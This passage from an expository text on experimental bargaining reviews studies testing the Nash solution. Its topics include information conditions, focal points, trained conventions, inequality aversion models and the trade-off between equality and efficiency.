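The results from the partly informed pairs have two possible explanations. People who can't compare their money payoffs may bargain as Nash's axioms require, including scale invariance. Or they may simply split the quantity they can both see in half, which in this game is also the Nash solution. Roth and Malouf designed their 1982 chip experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

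They changed the scale of the payoffs in two ways. Half the pairs had the one-cent and three-cent chips described in the previous section, but only some of these pairs knew both values. The second change was visible to everybody. In two of the four games, player 1 gave up two chips for every chip that went to player 2, so player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75.

Suppose two players split 100 chips 50/50 in the ordinary game. The two-for-one game multiplies player 1's possible payoffs by 1.5 and player 2's by 0.75, so scale invariance requires 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2, a gap of 37.5. Players who just want equal numbers of chips will still choose 50 each, which the two-for-one game also allows. The average gaps in the two-for-one games, with the second one capping player 2 at 60 chips, were these:

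| Cents per chip (players 1 and 2) | Know each other's chip values? | Gap under Nash, no cap | Gap with equal money | Actual gap, no cap | Actual gap, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | yes | 37.5 | 0 | 2.09 | 1.36 |
| 1 and 1 | no | 37.5 | 0 | 7.27 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | yes | 37.5 | 60 | 44.75 | 51.50 |
| 1 and 3 | no | 37.5 | 60 | 3.79 | 2.20 |

Players who knew only the value of their own chips split the chips almost equally, and Roth and Malouf could reject the gap of 37.5 that the Nash solution predicted (p < 0.001). So the Nash solution's success in 1979 owed more to the design of the game than to the axioms, because in that game the Nash solution coincided with equal shares of what players could see.

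The third row gives averages for the games in which both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much. Of the 24 agreements, 14 gave player 1 exactly 90 chips and player 2 exactly 30, so that each earned 90 cents. Several others were much closer to equal chips, and one gave player 2 more chips than player 1. Roth and Malouf summarise the fully informed games as falling about halfway between equal chips and equal money, which describes the mean better than it describes most of the pairs.

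The 1982 paper also includes a small test of how willing people are to waste lottery tickets to keep shares equal. In one game, with $5 and $10 prizes, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, the same limits as in the earlier example that separates strictly equal gains from the version that puts efficiency first. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose the efficient 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each. In another game the pair could share 90 tickets, but player 2 could have no more than 40. Ten of 19 pairs chose 50 and 40, the efficient split nearest to equality, and one chose 40 each. Four of these pairs reached no agreement, whereas every pair in the first game did. The first game had only one efficient outcome, so there was little to argue about. In the second, player 1 could push for more than 50 tickets, and did so successfully in three agreements.

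In the 60-and-30 game, player 1 could have the extra tickets without anyone giving anything up, so this is weak evidence about what people will sacrifice for equality. It does suggest that the version of "equal gains" that puts efficiency first describes bargainers better.

### Chips that stand for money

Information about money could matter simply because it changes what players can say. A player who knows both prizes can argue "your prize is three times mine, so I should get more tickets", which an uninformed player can't. In game theory, the messages a player can send are part of the player's strategies, so a theorist could say that the two versions of the 1979 experiment were different games.

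*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes an experiment Roth, Malouf and Murnighan published in 1981 that tested this. Pairs again bargained over lottery tickets, but the experimenters stated each prize as a number of chips with a cash value. In the low-information version, players knew nothing about the other player's prize. In the intermediate version they knew how many chips it contained but not what the chips were worth, and in the high-information version they knew both.

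In the intermediate version, a player could say everything that a fully informed player could say in 1979, with "chips" in place of "dollars". If the arguments available to the players produced the shift, those with fewer chips in their prize should have won more than half of the tickets.

Pairs who knew only the number of chips divided the tickets about equally, as did pairs who knew nothing about the other's prize. Pairs who knew the cash values behaved like the fully informed pairs in the 1979 experiment. Roth and Schoumaker conclude that people respond differently to information about a familiar commodity such as money than to information about an artificial one.

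In the lectures *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) summarises the pattern as a ranking of equal-sharing norms. Players equalise expected money if both know enough to do so. Otherwise they equalise tickets, and equal shares in chips come last. This is compatible with the 1982 experiment, in which people equalised chips, because there they were dividing the chips themselves. In the 1981 experiment they divided tickets, and the chips only described the prize.

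A simpler explanation for why the chips had so little effect may be that people found them uninformative about the money they cared about, rather than meaningless. In half of the 1981 games, the player with more chips had the less valuable prize. A bargainer who doesn't know what the other's chips are worth can't tell whether equalising chips would make the money more or less equal, so "you have more chips" is a poor argument.

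### Who knows, and who knows that the other knows

In all these experiments, either both players knew the other's payoff or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied each player's knowledge separately. One player could win $20 and the other $5. They could divide the tickets in any way, and a split of 20 for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player gave each an expected $4. Each player knew their own prize. Depending on the condition, neither player, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or both also knew the other's prize.

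Roth and Murnighan also varied whether it was common knowledge who knew which prizes. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. For half the pairs, the shared instructions explained who would learn what, so a $5 player might learn that the $20 player was seeing both prizes. Players in the other pairs heard only that their partner might or might not know their prize.

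The agreement depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Crawford reports that agreements clustered around 50/50 when the $5 player didn't know both, and moved more than halfway towards equal expected money when that player did. What the $20 player knew mattered much less.

Players in this experiment could tell each other their prizes. The transcripts show that when only the $20 player knew both prizes, and both players knew this, the $20 player usually refused to reveal the larger prize. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them still settled for 50/50. The agreements alone would therefore give the false impression that both sides found 50/50 fair.

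A defender of Nash might reply that players care about each other's winnings, so tickets never measured their utilities. Roth and Malouf reject this reply because no experiment could ever count against the theory if a theorist could revise the players' utilities after seeing the outcome. The utilities have to be things the experimenter can measure separately from the bargaining. The secrecy of the $20 players is another problem for the reply, since someone who wanted equal winnings for their own sake would have no reason to hide the larger prize. But their secrecy doesn't rule out resentment among the $5 players. A $5 player who hates coming out behind will demand more than half the tickets after learning about the $20 prize, but will have no specific reason to if they never learn of it, so resentment would also make the $5 player's knowledge the decisive factor.

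The share of pairs who failed to agree also varied, according to the figures in *Nash Bargaining*:

| Who knows both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

In the table, uncertainty about what the other side knew went with more breakdowns when the $5 player knew both prizes, but slightly fewer when the $5 player didn't. Roth and Schoumaker's summary, that breakdowns are more frequent when information is not common knowledge, therefore fits only the first case.

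A likely reason is that an informed $5 player asks for much more than half, and a $20 player who can't tell whether the other is informed may take this for a bluff. If the $20 player knows that the $5 player has seen both prizes, the same demand is less likely to look like a bluff. Roth later modelled the breakdowns as failed attempts to coordinate, with some players aiming at 50/50 and others at equal money.

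Whatever explains the results, players weren't simply making mistakes. Where information was not common knowledge, Roth and Murnighan found almost no departure from equilibrium, meaning that players couldn't have done noticeably better by using their information differently, given how the others behaved. Nash's solution also doesn't allow for breakdowns in bargaining, yet in every version of the experiment at least one pair in thirteen left with nothing, even though both players knew every possible split of the tickets and what it was worth to each.

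### Do lottery tickets really control attitudes to risk?

The proof that a share of tickets equals a utility depends on assumptions about people's preferences. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019) name two of the assumptions in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*. People must prefer a higher chance of the large prize to a lower one, and they must treat a gamble over tickets as equivalent to its overall chance of winning. Under the second assumption, a 50% chance of 80 tickets is as good as 40 tickets for sure. Bargainers face this sort of choice whenever they consider holding out for more tickets and risking a breakdown.

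Oechssler and Sofianos tested it on 119 people in Heidelberg who could win 5 euros, with each token adding one percentage point to their chance. In one task they picked one of four coin flips. The safest paid 38 tokens on either side, and the others paid 52 or 28, 72 or 16, and 84 or nothing. The 72-or-16 flip has the highest average, 44 tokens, so anyone who just wants the best chance of 5 euros should pick it. 34% did, and 58% chose one of the two safer flips. In ten separate choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, 17% chose as the theory requires. Of the 110 people with usable answers in both tasks, 11 chose as the theory requires in both. People paid directly in money in the same laboratory had done about as well.

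Researchers disagree about how well lottery tickets induce risk neutrality. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995), in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, found larger departures from risk neutrality with tickets than with money. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, found a significant shift towards risk neutrality in a deliberately simple test. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in the published version of the Heidelberg study, report modest evidence that tickets might move people slightly towards risk neutrality.

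Practice may explain part of the disagreement. Berg and colleagues pooled several experiments on sealed-bid auctions. Bidders paid in money typically bid more than risk-neutral bidders would, and the excess grew by about 11 cents for each extra dollar the item was worth to them. Among bidders who were new to auctions and paid in tickets, the excess grew by about 5 cents per dollar, and by less than 1 cent when they returned for a second session. Bidders who had already taken part in auctions for money kept bidding the same way when paid in tickets.

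So a share of tickets is probably a rough measure of utility, especially for people new to the procedure. This weakens the claim that Nash's solution requires exactly 50/50 in these games, but it weakens the finding about information much less. The fully and partly informed pairs of 1979 had the same tickets and prizes, so players' caution could explain a gap of 34.60 in one group and −2.50 in the other only if it depended on the *other* player's prize.

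The 1982 chips experiment is also a useful check because it paid in cash rather than using lotteries. In the game that most closely matched the 1979 one, the informed pairs moved towards equal money by almost exactly the same amount as in 1979.

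## Is the equal split a fairness judgment or an easy point to agree on?

There are two main explanations for why so many of these bargainers settled on equal shares. People may dislike unequal outcomes and be willing to give something up to avoid them. Or they may simply need to agree on some division, and the equal one is the easiest for both sides to find.

If the equal split is only a convention, people could come to accept a formula such as Nash's once everybody expects it to be used. But if they choose the equal split because they dislike inequality, they will resist an unequal division even when they expect it.

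The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known example, recounted in an American Economic Association article, Schelling asked students where and when they would meet someone in New York without arranging it beforehand, and many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling thought that bargainers face a similar problem. There is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, so each would concede a little more if it had to, and the other knows it. Each side therefore insists on whatever it expects the other to accept.

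*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) retells another of Schelling's examples, in which two army commanders both stop at a river because each expects the other to stop there, even if this leaves one of them with less land. Schelling argued that talking doesn't remove the need to anticipate the other side, since shortly before a deadline each side must make a last decision without hearing the other's.

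### Two focal points and the breakdowns between them

Roth turned this idea into a model in *Toward a Focal-Point Theory of Bargaining* (1985), which Crawford summarises. When both players know both prizes, two divisions stand out, equal tickets and equal expected money, and the model assumes that each player considers only these two. With Roth and Murnighan's prizes of $20 and $5, the $5 player can hold out for 80 tickets (equal money) or settle for 50, and the $20 player can hold out for 50 or settle for 20. Under the rules of the Nash demand game, the possible results are these:

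| | $20 player holds out for 50 | $20 player settles for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 player holds out for 80 | 0 and 0 | 80 and 20 |
| $5 player settles for 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 20 |

(Tickets, the $5 player's first.)

If each player is confident about what the other will do, they reach 80/20 or 50/50. In a third equilibrium, neither is confident and each holds out with some probability. The $5 player gets 50 tickets for certain by settling. Holding out gets them 80 tickets if the $20 player settles and none otherwise. The two choices are equally good when the $20 player holds out 37.5% of the time. By the same calculation, the $5 player holds out 60% of the time. Both therefore hold out in 22.5% of pairs, which get nothing.

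The actual rates were 17% and 26% when both players knew both prizes, so the predicted rate is about right. But it assumes that 30 tickets remain unclaimed if both players settle, and people who can talk are unlikely to leave them there. If they shared those tickets equally, the predicted rate would fall to about 10%.

The model also implies that breakdowns become rarer as the two divisions get closer together. According to Crawford, a more comprehensive 1988 experiment showed that the model doesn't fully explain how the breakdown rate varies. The model also doesn't explain why some pairs failed to agree when neither player knew the other's prize. In that case, 50/50 was the only equal split both could work out unless someone disclosed a prize.

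### Teaching people what to expect

If expectations decide the outcome, changing what people are used to should change the outcome. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with 30 students. In each game one player could win $40 and the other $10, and the screen showed what any division was worth to both in expected money. The players stated their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, each player could either repeat their own or accept the other's offer.

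Everyone played 25 games. In two of the three groups, the students played the first 15 against a computer but believed they were facing people. For one of these groups, the computer was programmed to insist on equal money. It never took less than 75 tickets in the $10 role, and accepted as few as 20 in the $40 role. For the other, it was programmed to insist on equal tickets in the same way. The third group played against people throughout. From game 16 on, all the students played against people, and each could see the opponent's results from games 11 to 15.

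The students still favored the kind of split the computer had taught them. In the group that had learned equal money, the $40 player got 27 tickets on average when the pair agreed. In the group that had learned equal tickets, the average was just under 50, and 32 of the 41 agreements were exactly 50/50. In the untrained group, it was 43. The gaps did not appear to narrow over the ten games. Nine of the 50 negotiations failed in each trained group, compared with 15 in the untrained group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

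So the same game can sustain two different conventions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people have one fixed idea of fairness. However, each group had only ten members, who kept meeting each other, so the experiment provides little more than one observation per group. Both conventions also split something equally. Roth and Schoumaker describe, but did not test, a case in which a person's opponents have always conceded 80% of a sum of money. They argue that a new opponent who knew this would find it risky to demand more than 20%.

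Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, came closer to it by steering people towards one of four solutions from bargaining theory, three of them unequal. Groups of twelve Michigan undergraduates played the Nash demand game for lottery tickets, taking turns as player I, who could get up to 10 tickets a game, and player II, who could get up to 5. They first played ten practice games against robots whose demands converged on the chosen solution. They then played 40 games against each other. The screen showed the latest demands of everyone they might meet and, in the main version, how many tickets any demand would earn on average against those demands.

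| Solution the robots converged on | Demands at that solution | First games against people | Last games | What students called fair for player I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gain | 4.1 and 4.1 | 4.8 and 3.8 | 6.7 and 3.5 | 5.6 to 7.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 and 3.4 | 6.5 and 3.3 | 7.6 and 3.2 | 6.9 to 7.9 |
| Nash | 8.4 and 2.9 | 8.0 and 3.0 | 8.3 and 3.0 | 8.0 to 8.2 |
| Utilitarian sum | 9.9 and 2.1 | 9.0 and 2.3 | 8.5 and 2.8 | 7.9 to 9.0 |

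(Tickets, player I's first. The demands are averages of the sessions' medians, and the last column gives the lowest and highest session median.)

The students began near the solution the robots had led them to. Those who started at the equal-gain or utilitarian solution then drifted away, while those who started at the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stayed fairly close. Binmore and colleagues explain this by self-interest. Demands slightly outside the feasible set had some chance of success, which removes most of the equilibria of the ordinary demand game. The remaining equilibria ran from 6.3 and 3.6 tickets to 9.3 and 2.5, a range that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions but not the equal-gain or utilitarian ones. At first a typical player could gain about half a ticket a game, worth five cents, by changing their demand, but by the end the possible gain was about a third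 of a cent.

The experiment doesn't show whether Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky describes people better, since both solutions were in the range where nobody had much reason to move. The screen also showed the most profitable demand, which could have prompted people to choose it. Binmore and colleagues ran five more sessions without that indicator, all starting from equal gains, and the students drifted even further, to 7.3 and 3.3.

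Afterwards the students said what they thought was a fair amount for each player. The median answer in a session followed the median of the final demands almost one for one. The median fair amount for player I was between 5.6 and 7.1 tickets in sessions after practice with the equal-gain robots, and between 7.9 and 9.0 after practice with the utilitarian robots, although the game was identical. Individual answers varied far more, and a person's own last demand explained only 14% of the variation. When Binmore and colleagues asked whether people ought to "play fair" in this game or could use whatever bargaining power they had, 89 of the 252 students chose playing fair.

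This is good evidence that experience shapes what people call fair, but weaker evidence that they don't mind inequality. The students kept switching roles, so a division of 8.4 and 2.9 tickets gave everyone about the same over the session. It also gave them more than equal gains in every game would have (an average of 5.65 tickets a game instead of 4.1), so even a student who hated unequal earnings had no reason to object.

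### Cues that have nothing to do with money

Isoni and colleagues point out that equal splits are a poor test of focal points, because people may like equality for its own sake. People are unlikely to prefer one label or location to another, so if labels or locations change the outcome, the players must be using them to coordinate.

In a 2013 experiment by Isoni and others, two players saw discs with money values on a grid, with a "base" for each player. Each player claimed discs without communicating, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. When there were two discs, worth 6 and 5, about three quarters of players claimed the one nearer their own base, including players whose nearer disc was worth less. Pairs earned 65% of the available money, against 49% when the discs' positions favoured neither player. The gap shrank to 51% against 46% when the discs were worth 8 and 3,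 and almost disappeared when they were worth 10 and 1.

Playing cards had a similar effect in 1992, when Judith Mehta and two colleagues dealt two players four cards each from a pack of aces and twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and the players had to divide the money by stating demands. The aces were dealt by chance, but they still affected what players demanded. Among players with two aces, 95% demanded £5. With one ace, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50. Players with three aces were more cautious. Of these, 52% demanded £5, 24% demanded £6, and only 12% demanded the £7.50 that matched their cards.

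Arbitrary cues have less influence, however, when people can negotiate openly. In 2014 Isoni's group gave players of the disc game 90 seconds to make and change claims openly. The players rarely left discs unclaimed, and they divided the money as equally as the discs allowed. The discs' positions mattered only when more than one division was as equal as possible, and then they influenced who got the larger share. Schelling had expected such cues to work as well in open negotiation as in silence. Equality may be a much stronger cue than nearness, but a dislike of inequality would produce the same result.

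### A formula for disliking inequality

Economists often model this dislike with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, and which Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, applies to bargaining. For two people, A's utility is

$$u_A = x_A - \alpha_A \max(x_B - x_A,\, 0) - \beta_A \max(x_A - x_B,\, 0).$$

Here $\alpha_A$ is how much A minds each dollar of being behind, and $\beta_A$ is how much A minds each dollar of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

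Suppose A proposes to keep 80 of 100 dollars, and both people have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. B's utility is 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so B refuses, since both get zero without a deal. B will accept nothing below 25 dollars. A prefers 80/20 to an equal split, because it gives A a utility of 80 − 0.25 × 60 = 65 rather than 50. A would prefer the equal split only with a β above 0.5, because each extra dollar A keeps widens the gap by two dollars.

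A defender of Nash can argue that experimenters applied the formula to the wrong numbers. Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, include fairness in the utilities before maximising the product of the gains. This can make the formula fit results it had failed to predict. Take the 100 tokens that are worth one dollar each to A and two to B, where people equalise the money and not the tokens. Starting from equal money, moving one token to B costs A 1 + 3α in utility, because A loses a dollar and falls three dollars behind. B gains 2 − 3β, because B receives two dollars but moves three dollars ahead. Since both start with the same utility, the product rises only if B gains more than A loses, which requires α + β to be less than a third. With even a moderate dislike of inequality, the Nash solution is therefore equal money, as in the experiments.

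### Does the Nash solution still predict anything?

However, a theorist who has seen an agreement can almost always choose α and β to make it the Nash solution. Suppose again that A and B divide 100 dollars and that A gets 30 without a deal. The Nash solution is 65/35 if neither minds inequality, about 58/42 if α and β are 0.1 for both, and 50/50 if they are 0.2. When two people divide cash and neither gets anything without a deal, the answer is 50/50 whatever α and β are, so we can learn nothing about them from the most common experiment.

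Birkeland and Tungodden's model is even more flexible, because each person can have their own idea of a fair share. But it does predict that if two people care enough about fairness and their ideas of fair shares add up to more than the total, there is no deal both would accept. In one of their examples, one person thinks they deserve 80% and the other 75%. With a weight on fairness close to what other researchers had estimated, they would accept no less than 54% and 50%, which together exceed the total. This means that breakdowns, which Roth explained as failed coordination, can also come from conflicting ideas of fairness.

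In *Money or morality*, Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019) had 72 students earn money through tasks and a coin toss, then bargain in pairs over the joint sum. A Nash formula with fairness terms explained 96% of the variation in accepted offers, but only when the "fair" share was set by whichever of four principles gave the proposer the most. The principles students had endorsed in a questionnaire beforehand hardly affected their offers. A "fair share" that changes with the bargainer's position works much like self-interest, so the good fit is weak evidence that bargainers pursue fairness.

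The formula can be tested if researchers measure the preferences separately. Schwaninger did this in an experiment where two people divided money among themselves and a third person who had no say. The Nash solution's predictions changed sharply depending on how dislike of inequality was modelled. The Fehr–Schmidt version fitted best, and the preferences inferred from the bargaining correlated strongly with those the same people showed when they decided alone. When the third person got anything, the two bargainers kept equal amounts in 94% of cases. Even so, most agreements gave the third person either nothing or exactly a third, which are also the two most obvious focal points.

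So Nash's formula can still make some testable predictions if the utilities are measured separately from the deal it is supposed to explain. Much of the prediction then comes from the preferences. In the extreme case, two people dividing cash both have a β above 0.5, so both like 50/50 best and any efficient rule would choose it.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Refusals are the clearest evidence that people dislike inequality. In the ultimatum game, the responder has nothing left to coordinate, since accepting an offer brings the money for certain. Yet Isoni and colleagues report that people often reject offers below 20%. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, conclude that generous offers come mainly from strategy and expectations, and little from a private taste for equity. That may well be true of proposers,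 but they have reason to expect refusals only because some responders do refuse.

Focal points also don't easily explain why some hen farmers accepted equal earnings of 100 when they could have quit with 180, because these farmers did not need an agreement. Quitting would have left the other farmer with 30, so by the Fehr–Schmidt formula their β must have been above 0.53, unless they were hoping for similar kindness when the roles changed. The $5 players who suspected unfair treatment are better evidence for focal points. They still settled for 50/50, which Crawford attributes to the risk of ending up with nothing.

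The equal split is probably both a fairness judgment and an easy point to agree on. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* examined a game in which players take turns making offers and delay costs one of them more than the other. A model in which people gradually adjust towards their most profitable offer predicted the direction of the changes in opening proposals, but it needed a bias towards refusing unequal offers to predict the size of those changes.

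A sharper test would combine the two training experiments. Roth and Schoumaker kept people in fixed roles but taught them only conventions that were equal in some sense, while Binmore and colleagues taught unequal ones to people who swapped roles. The new test would give two people identical prizes and fixed roles, and use programmed opponents to teach one to expect 80% and the other 20%. If the equal split is only a focal point, the 80/20 convention should last when they play each other. If people dislike being behind, those offered 20% should start refusing, even though they know what to expect.

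## Will people give up equality for a larger total?

Experiments in which people split a fixed sum can't show whether they will give up equality for a larger total. When two people divide 100 dollars, every full split adds up to 100, so those who choose 50/50 give up nothing for equality, and we can't tell how much they would give up. The experiments with poker chips and with buyers short of money did put equality in conflict with the total, but neither increased the amount people had to give up for equality step by step while holding everything else fixed.

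Many real bargains involve a conflict between equality and a larger total. Suppose two siblings inherit a house. They can sell it and split the proceeds, or one can keep it and pay the other a small rent. Keeping it may be worth more in total if the house would sell for a low price. A large enough payment would restore equality, but the sibling who keeps the house may not have the money. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) studies choices of this kind.

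### Two or three deals to choose from

Their 112 participants at the University of East Anglia each bargained over 22 sets of two or three contracts, with partners who changed from round to round. A contract fixed how many points each person got. Pairs had 120 seconds to send messages and click on contracts. They had a deal once both had clicked on the same one, and otherwise both got nothing. Twenty points were worth £1, and three randomly chosen rounds counted for payment.

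One set contained three deals, which gave the first and second players 60 points each, 40 and 120, or 120 and 40. If players care only about their own points, the Nash solution is an unequal deal, because 40 × 120 = 4,800 is more than 60 × 60 = 3,600. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each player's points as a fraction of the most that player could get, which is 120 for both. When the options are a short list, the solution is the deal in which the lower of the two fractions is highest. The equal deal gives each player half, while an unequal one leaves one player with a third, so the solution is 60 each.

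The table shows the six three-contract sets in which the equal deal was Pareto efficient. The third column gives the number of points the favoured player gains for each point the other player loses when the two move away from the equal deal.

| Equal deal | Unequal deals (either way round) | Gain per point given up | Nash picks | Kalai–Smorodinsky picks | Chose equal | Chose unequal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
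| 80 each | 40 and 120 | 1 | equal | equal | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| 70 each | 40 and 120 | 1.7 | equal | equal | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 50 each | 40 and 70 | 2 | unequal | equal | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| 60 each | 40 and 120 | 3 | unequal | equal | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| 50 each | 40 and 120 | 7 | unequal | equal | 46% | 43% | 11% |
| 50 each | 40 and 240 | 19 | unequal | equal | 36% | 51% | 13% |

Almost everyone chose equality when it didn't reduce the total. As the loss grew, more pairs chose an unequal deal, although the gap between the two players' payoffs also widened in the last rows. Neither solution predicts this gradual change. Nash's implies a sudden switch to an unequal deal when equality falls from 70 to 60 points each, but the share choosing equality fell only from 83% to 79%. Kalai–Smorodinsky implies equality throughout, which matches what most pairs chose at the top of the table but not at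 the bottom.

When only one unequal deal was available, the two solutions always prescribed the same deal. Both prescribe 40 and 120 over 60 each, but 64% of pairs chose 60 each and 30% chose the unequal deal. Both also prescribe 40 and 120 over 50 each, and in that case 59% of pairs chose the unequal deal.

Either solution can fit better if some people care about more than their own points, but Kalai–Smorodinsky needs people who value the other player's earnings, while Nash needs people who dislike inequality. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, an unequal deal in the table's last row requires at least one player who values the other's earnings. If a share $p$ of people are like that, a pair contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. This probability must be at least about a half to match that row, so $p$ must be at least about 29%. By the same reasoning, at least 46% of people must dislike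 inequality for the Nash solution to explain why 71% of pairs chose 50 each over 40 and 70.

### Equality that wastes money

In ten of the 22 sets, the equal deal was Pareto inefficient, and no more than 9% of pairs chose it in any of these. Offered 50 each or 60 and 240, 55 of 56 pairs took the unequal deal and the other pair failed to agree. Even when the choice was 40 each or 40 and 120, so that one player gained nothing from the unequal deal, 93% chose the unequal deal.

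These figures suggest that many people mind being behind less than the Fehr–Schmidt examples in the previous section assumed. When the choice was 50 each or 40 and 240, 61% of pairs took the unequal deal. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the player with 40 points has a utility of 40 − 200α, which is more than the zero from refusing only if α is below 0.2. Responders in ultimatum games often reject shares as small as this player's 14%. One likely reason players accepted such a small share here is that the favoured player could not hand over any of the extra points, so a demand for 240 looked less greedy.

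Players may also have given up equality because they expected to take turns. Somebody who accepted 40 in one round might be offered 240 in the next, though probably by a different partner. When pairs chose between 50 each and a split of 40 and 120, about a quarter of them talked about past or future rounds, and 39% used arguments such as "I gain more than you lose". Galeotti and colleagues doubt that people followed a rule for the whole session, because the share choosing equality varied so much between sets. But the share would also vary if players traded favours only when they had to give up little.

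### Rock, paper, scissors

When a set of contracts included two mirror-image unequal deals, a quarter of pairs settled on one by playing rock-paper-scissors. They typed their moves into the chat at an agreed point on the countdown, and the loser nearly always then clicked on the winner's preferred contract, though nothing obliged them to. Just under half of the unequal agreements in these sets were reached this way.

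Accepting an unequal outcome doesn't always mean abandoning equality. These pairs gave each player the same chance of the larger amount. But when the choice was between 60 each and a single deal of 40 and 120, 30% of pairs reached a standoff in which each player asked for a different deal, and none of them used the game to settle it. People seem to accept a random choice between mirror-image deals, but not between an equal deal and one that favors one player.

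If two players use a fair game to decide who gets 120 points and who gets 40, each gets 80 on average. If we count this game as one of the options, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both choose it for risk-neutral players whenever the equal deal gives each player less than 80. But 79% of pairs who could have played such a game took 60 each instead. Risk aversion doesn't easily explain this, because even a player whose utility is the square root of the points would prefer the game (an expected utility of 8.6, against 7.7 for the equal deal). The pairs may not have thought of playing, or they may have feared that the loser would back out.

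### The equal deal as a compromise

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) implies that removing the deal of 120 and 40 from a set will never make the equal deal less popular, but it did in eight of the eleven comparisons. The share choosing 50 each over 40 and 120 was 46% when the deal of 120 and 40 was also available and 32% when it wasn't. For 60 each, the shares were 79% and 64%. Across all the sets, the average share choosing the equal deal was 40% with two unequal deals and 35% with one. This difference is modest (p = 0.05), and most of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

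Galeotti and colleagues explain this as a compromise effect. When there is only one unequal deal, equality is the best outcome for one player and the worst for the other, but a second unequal deal can make equality both players' second choice. No theory that satisfies IIA can accommodate this effect, however much players care about each other, as long as the value they place on a deal depends only on that deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can, because adding a deal that gives the first player 120 and the second 40 raises the most the first player could get, which makes accepting 40 a bigger concession.

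Nydegger and Owen's capped-dollar experiment was a weaker test of IIA, because a 50/50 split was equal and gave as large a total as any other split. In the sets that produced the compromise effect, no equal deal also gave the largest total.

The effect depends on how attractive equality already is. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, ran two further experiments, the first with 272 people. When the alternative was 40 and 120, about 90% of pairs chose 60 each, and adding the mirror-image deal, 120 and 40, made no significant difference. When the equal deal was 50 each, adding 120 and 40 raised its share from 69% to 77%. A nearly equal deal, 65 and 55, attracted 75% of pairs, compared with 92% for 60 each. Adding 120 and 40 raised its share to 88%. Adding 55 and 45, which is worse for both players than 65 and 55, raised it by about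 as much, although nobody chose 55 and 45.

Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), in *What Price Compromise?*, found people giving up some of their combined chance of winning in order to have equal chances. Pairs of students in York had to agree on a bag from which to draw a ball. Bag A gave one player a 75% chance of a prize and the other 25%, and bag B reversed the odds. Bag C gave each a 40% chance, because two of its ten balls were red and won nothing for either player. The students bargained anonymously by computer, without knowing what the prizes were worth, which made it hard to agree to share them afterwards.

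The Nash axioms rule out bag C, because the product of the players' chances is 0.16 for C and 0.1875 for bags A and B. Giving one side more bargaining power doesn't make C the solution, since it raises the score of either A or B. Yet 46 of 64 pairings (72%) agreed on bag C, most of them on the first proposal. In a version with one red ball among nine, where the axioms allow bag C, 66% agreed on it. One student told a partner that "reds are a fair price to pay for equality".

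A defender of Nash could still reply that players mildly dislike seeing the other player win. Bone and colleagues show that such a dislike makes bag C easier to justify, although concern for the other player makes it even harder. If the other's win is one tenth as bad as one's own win is good, the Nash products become 0.127 for A and B and 0.130 for C. The experiment also did not compare a larger set of bags with a smaller one, so it is less direct evidence against IIA than the comparisons between contract sets.

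### Why some pairs keep a deal that is worse for both

In one experiment, about half the pairs who reached an agreement chose an equal division over one that would have given both players more. Herreiner and Puppe (2009), in *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, had 192 people in Bonn work in pairs, with ten minutes to talk, to divide four indivisible objects between them. Combinations of objects were worth different amounts to the two players. In one problem, one division gave both players 45 units of experimental currency, and another gave them 46 and 75. Of the 43 pairs who agreed, 22 took 45 each and 19 took the division that was better for both. Choosing the equal division cost one player about 4 cents and the other €1.25.

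Herreiner and Puppe conclude that bargainers start from the most equal division and move to one that is better for both only if it doesn't create too much inequality. The chat records support the first part. Of the 19 pairs who chose the better division, 46 and 75, 13 had mentioned the equal division earlier. But only four of the 22 pairs who settled on equality discussed a division that was better for both, so some of the others may have overlooked it. It was easier to miss here than in experiments where people choose from two or three contracts on a screen, because each player had sixteen possible bundles to compare with the partner's. Some pairs may also have noticed it without saying so, since eight of the 19 pairs who chose the better division didn't describe it as better for both.

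Their rule also says that people will choose the equal division if no other division is better for both. People usually did so in Bonn, where the total from such equal divisions was close to the largest available. The rule fails when another division has a much larger total, such as 40 and 120 instead of 50 each.

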